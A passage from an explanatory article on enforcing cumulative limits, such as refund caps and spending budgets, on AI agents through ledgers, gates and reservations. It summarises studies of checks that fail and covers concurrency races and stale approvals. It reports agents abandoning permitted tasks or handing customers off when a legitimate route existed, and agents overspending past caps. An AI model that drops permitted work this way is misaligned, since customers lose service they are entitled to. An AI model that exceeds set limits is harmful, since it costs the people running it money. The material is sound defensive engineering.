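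Uddin and colleagues compared it with an ordinary tool-calling agent on 298 tasks in four areas, with four attempts per task. These are the success rates for single attempts, without and with LedgerAgent:

| Area | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 69.0% → 74.0% | 66.5% → 76.0% | 61.5% → 63.0% |
| Retail | 57.5% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 67.1% | 33.6% → 58.1% |
| Telecom | 90.8% → 76.5% | 80.3% → 75.9% | 81.8% → 74.8% |
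| Telehealth | 15.0% → 25.0% | 20.0% → 27.5% | 18.8% → 28.8% |

All three models did better in three areas and worse in telecom. The share of telecom tasks that Kimi K2.5 completed in all four attempts also fell, from 71.9% to 64.0%, but the other two models became more consistent. GLM-5's share, for example, rose from 50.9% to 62.3%.

Telecom is the only area where the simulated customer can also change the shared records. A saved record can therefore go out of date without any action by the agent, which might explain part of the drop. The error analysis doesn't settle this. With LedgerAgent, 98.7% of telecom failures involved a required action that the agent never took, but the paper gives no matching breakdown for the ordinary agent. The paper describes a notable improvement on telecom tasks that require the agent to change something. This is hard to reconcile with the lower single-attempt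 rates, because those tasks make up 94 of the 114 telecom tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the ledger and how much from the gate. The paper credits both and mentions ablations, which are tests with one part removed, but gives no figures for them. The closest substitute is the telehealth results, because the gate had no rules there and only the ledger could help. Single-attempt success rose by 7.5 to 10 points, but there were only 20 tasks, and the number that GLM-5 completed on all four attempts fell.

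### An approximate count beside the model

Some totals take a lot of memory to keep exactly. An exact count of distinct customers, for example, needs a list of names that grows with each new customer. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximate method called HyperLogLog, which stores a sketch of only about 2 kilobytes however many customers there are. Software updates the sketch while the model reads the records, then adds the estimated count to the model's input. The model's weights don't change.

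HyperLogLog uses a fixed formula to turn each name into a row of random-looking bits. Some of the bits select one of 2,048 slots, and the software counts the zeros at the start of the remaining bits. Each slot stores the length of its longest run of zeros. A run of at least ten zeros occurs for about one name in 1,000, so long runs indicate many different names. A repeated name produces the same bits and changes nothing. To merge two sketches, the software keeps the larger value in each slot, so a customer who appears in both still counts once.

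The typical error is about 1.04/√m for m slots, or 2.3% for 2,048. Halving the error takes four times as many slots.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 3,969 questions about records from OOLONG. The models chose between two answers, such as acting immediately or continuing to monitor, depending on whether a count exceeded a threshold. Gemma 4 was right 99.2% of the time with the sketch and 100% with an exact count. Qwen 3.6 was right 89.0% of the time with the sketch and 93.0% with an exact count, so it sometimes answered wrong even when given the right number.

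On a matched set of 174 questions, one for each collection of records, using the sketch instead of having the model read the records directly raised accuracy by 56.3 percentage points for Gemma and 63.2 for Qwen. However, 80 of the collections were too long for the models' 150,000-token limit, and direct reading was marked wrong on those questions. On the 94 that fit, Gemma scored 100% with the sketch and 79.8% with the best method of direct reading, while Qwen scored 96.8% and 57.4%. The comparison also favored the sketch because the software built it from the dataset's own labels, so no model had to classify the records.

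In another test, Song and colleagues gave the models a false count that changed the correct answer. Gemma followed the false count every time and Qwen 92.8% of the time. The models would therefore probably use a correct total from a ledger, but they are also unlikely to catch a wrong one.

A sketch is a poor choice near a strict limit. Under Google's limit of 3,000 unique recipients, a 2% error at 2,950 is about 60 people, more than the 50 places left. HyperLogLog also can't add up amounts of money or show which customers it counted. When the models wrote programs to calculate the answers exactly, both scored 100% on a sample of 1,200 questions. Gemma used an average of 209 output tokens and Qwen used 1,260, compared with about two with the sketch. The extra tokens are worth using for a refund limit, and they aren't needed if software already keeps a ledger.

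### Missing checks and early checks

A correct ledger enforces a limit only if something compares the total with that limit at the right moment. Kurady and colleagues distinguish two ways enforcement can fail even though every step passes its own check.

A "cumulative sum violation" occurs when nothing checks the total. In one example, a rule limits each $90 purchase a purchasing agent makes, but no step compares the day's spending with the $250 limit. Adding that check fixes the problem.

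"Threshold laundering" occurs when software checks a total against a limit before the total is final. In the paper's example, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The first document lists $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which brings the losses to $285,000, but the check has already run and the insurer automatically issues a quote. Repeating the check on the final amount, just before the action takes effect, fixes the problem.

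A refund agent could make the same mistake with return postage. Suppose it has paid $400 and the gate approves a $90 refund, which would bring the total to $490. If a later step adds $15 for postage, the agent pays $105 and the total reaches $505. The gate therefore has to check the exact amount the payment system will receive, and nothing may change that amount afterwards.

Kurady and colleagues argue that running every check last works for one quantity but not for several that become final at different times. A process that settles losses, then a price, then the level of cover may have no single point late enough for all of them and early enough to prevent a bad decision. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often either failure happens.

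### Two agents at $360

A gate can check the right total at the right point in the process and still allow too much if several agents work at once. Suppose the UK store has paid $360 when two agents each receive a request for $90:

1. Agent A's gate reads $360, calculates $450 and approves the refund.
2. Agent B's gate also reads $360, because A's payment hasn't gone through yet, and approves its refund.
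3. Both agents pay.

The total is now $540. Both gates calculated correctly, and the ledger will record both payments accurately, but too late to stop either.

In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026), a team has used 9 of its 10 credits, and two agents each transfer one more from different accounts. The first transfer uses up the budget, so the second relies on an approval that is no longer valid. Peng and Wu call this "stale authorization". A database that checks only for conflicting changes to the same account misses the problem, because the two transfers conflict only over the team's budget.

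In a larger test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Two systems that checked the total before paying let through an average of about 80. One of them used Cedar, AWS's permissions language, with the current total attached to each request. When the software protected the total from other transfers between the check and the payment, exactly 50 went through.

Reservation provides this protection because the gate checks the total and writes the reserved entry in one indivisible step, and no other gate can read the total during that step. If agent A goes first, its reservation brings the committed amount to $450. Agent B's gate then calculates a total of $540 and rejects the request. Gates have to take turns only for this step, so other agents don't have to wait for A's payment to finish.

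The simplest alternative, a single lock that makes every payment in the company wait its turn, is safe but slow. Peng and Wu tested 16 separate budgets with operations that took 10 milliseconds each. They measured about 53 transfers per second with a single lock and 86 when transfers waited only for others that used the same budget. When the operations took almost no time, the single lock was slightly faster.

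Reservations matter even more when a person has to approve the payment. Suppose the store has paid $360 and an agent asks a manager to approve a $140 refund, which would bring the total to exactly $500. While the manager decides, another agent pays $90. The $140 refund would now bring the total to $590, so if the gate checks again, it has to refuse a refund that the manager has just approved. If the gate had reserved the $140 when the agent asked for approval, it would have refused the $90 refund instead.

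Peng and Wu tested this with approvals that took one second, while other transfers competed for the same budgets. Every approval stayed valid with reservations, whereas every pending approval became invalid when the software only rechecked the total afterwards. In a simple version of the test with reservations, all 16 transfers from unrelated budgets also went through during the wait. Under the heaviest load, only 12% of the unrelated transfers finished within the second, but the methods that only rechecked did little better, at 14% and 18%.

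These tests used scripted requests and a database that held both the budget and the transfers. A real refund usually goes through an outside payment company, which can't take part in the database's indivisible step. Peng and Wu leave that case to future work but outline a solution much like the steps R-107 went through. The software reserves the money, saves what it intends to do, sends the request with an idempotency key, and settles the reservation once it knows the outcome.

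### Reserving an amount that isn't known yet

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested reservation with real model calls and a limit on their cost. Three tasks ran at once under a shared cap of 60 units, where one unit is a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units, but the software had to use an estimate of 31 because the exact cost depends on the length of the reply.

| Method | Cap | Calls that ran | Amount spent | Trials over the cap |
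|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record the cost afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Lock the total and reserve before the call | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Give each task a third of the budget | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Give each task a third of the budget | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three tasks read the budget as unspent and went ahead. With the lock, one task reserved 31 units and the software blocked the other two, because two reservations would have come to 62 units, over the budget of 60. Two calls would have used only 46. With the budget split three ways, each task had 20 units, less than the 31-unit estimate, so none could start until Khan raised the cap. The model's settings made the 30 trials almost identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't estimate how often it occurs in practice.

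Khan's main proposal is to represent each budget as a value that a program can't copy or use twice. The Rust compiler can enforce this before the program runs, so it rejects a program in which two tasks share one budget without protection. A correctly locked counter in Python also stayed within the cap, but in the Rust version a programmer can't forget the lock.

In another experiment, five existing tools for limiting agents all let spending exceed a 2-cent cap in 30 of 30 runs. Three limited the number of steps, which is a poor substitute for limiting cost. The other two tracked cost but checked it only after each call, so they always allowed the call that broke the cap. A refund gate would fail in the same way if it checked the total without including the proposed refund.

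Refunds are easier to reserve than model calls, because the amount is known in advance. For an email to a mailing list, the software may have to reserve the largest possible number of recipients and release the unused portion afterwards. Khan's default method for model calls reserved four to six times the actual cost, and a more precise one added about one to two seconds per call.

### When the ledger's total is wrong

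The software may group events under the wrong scope. If the limit is $200 per customer but the software keeps a separate total for each account, the agent can pay $180 to each of Baker's two accounts without failing a check. Kurady and colleagues point out that keeping more records doesn't help when the software assigns them to the wrong groups. In Peng and Wu's system, developers must declare which budgets each action affects. Declaring too many only slows the system down, but omitting one leaves that budget unprotected.

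Payments can also bypass the ledger. If a support worker refunds $90 from the payment company's website, the ledger still shows $360 when $450 has left the account. Peng and Wu state that their guarantee excludes direct changes to the database, administrators' scripts and other tools that don't go through the gate. Regularly comparing the ledger with the payment company's records would reveal the missing refund, but the agent may already have acted on the wrong total by then.

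Misclassified events are harder to detect, because each classification can look reasonable. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance application with four possible problems, under a rule that three or more require a manager's review. One step corrects an address, another treats a past loss as a duplicate, and a third dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. The final check counts only one problem and doesn't send the application to a manager. Similarly, a refund agent's software might classify some payments as goodwill credits or price corrections and leave them out of the total.

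Recalculating from the original records can expose this if the earlier steps marked the entries they excluded, but not if those entries were deleted. Having a second language model review the classifications may not help much, because it could make the same judgement as the first.

### Blocked work and unwritten limits

A gate with a perfect total still blocks legitimate requests. In the APEX test, the ten requests the software blocked were as ordinary as the ten it allowed, but came later in the day. Reservations add to this problem because money set aside for a payment that never happens is unavailable to other customers. Releasing the money after a fixed time helps, but if the first payment is still on its way, both it and the next one may go through.

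How the model responds to a refusal also matters. In LedgerAgent's failed runs, 70.3% of the failures were required actions that the agent never took. Many of these agents looked up the right records but gave up or passed the customer to a person when they met an obstacle, such as a restriction on payment methods, even though the rules allowed another solution. An agent whose $90 refund exceeds the limit could likewise end the conversation when it should ask for approval.

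Finally, a gate enforces only the limits that someone has written down. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending on model calls, from public discussions of 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. One user lost $235 in four days, and the largest reported loss was about $2,150. In a wider set of 110 reports that adds feature requests and design gaps acknowledged by developers, Khan attributes 12 mainly to the lack of a working overall spending limit. Khan searched for such failures, so these counts don't measure how common they are. The number attributed to each cause is also uncertain, because two people who sorted the reports often disagreed.

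Adding a limit can be quick once the ledger exists. Peng and Wu made five changes to a spending policy, such as adding a limit per agent and lengthening the time window. The changes took 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code, most of which gave the policy access to new information. But someone has to think of the limit first. If the UK store has only its $500 daily limit, the gate will let Ames collect five $90 refunds in one afternoon.
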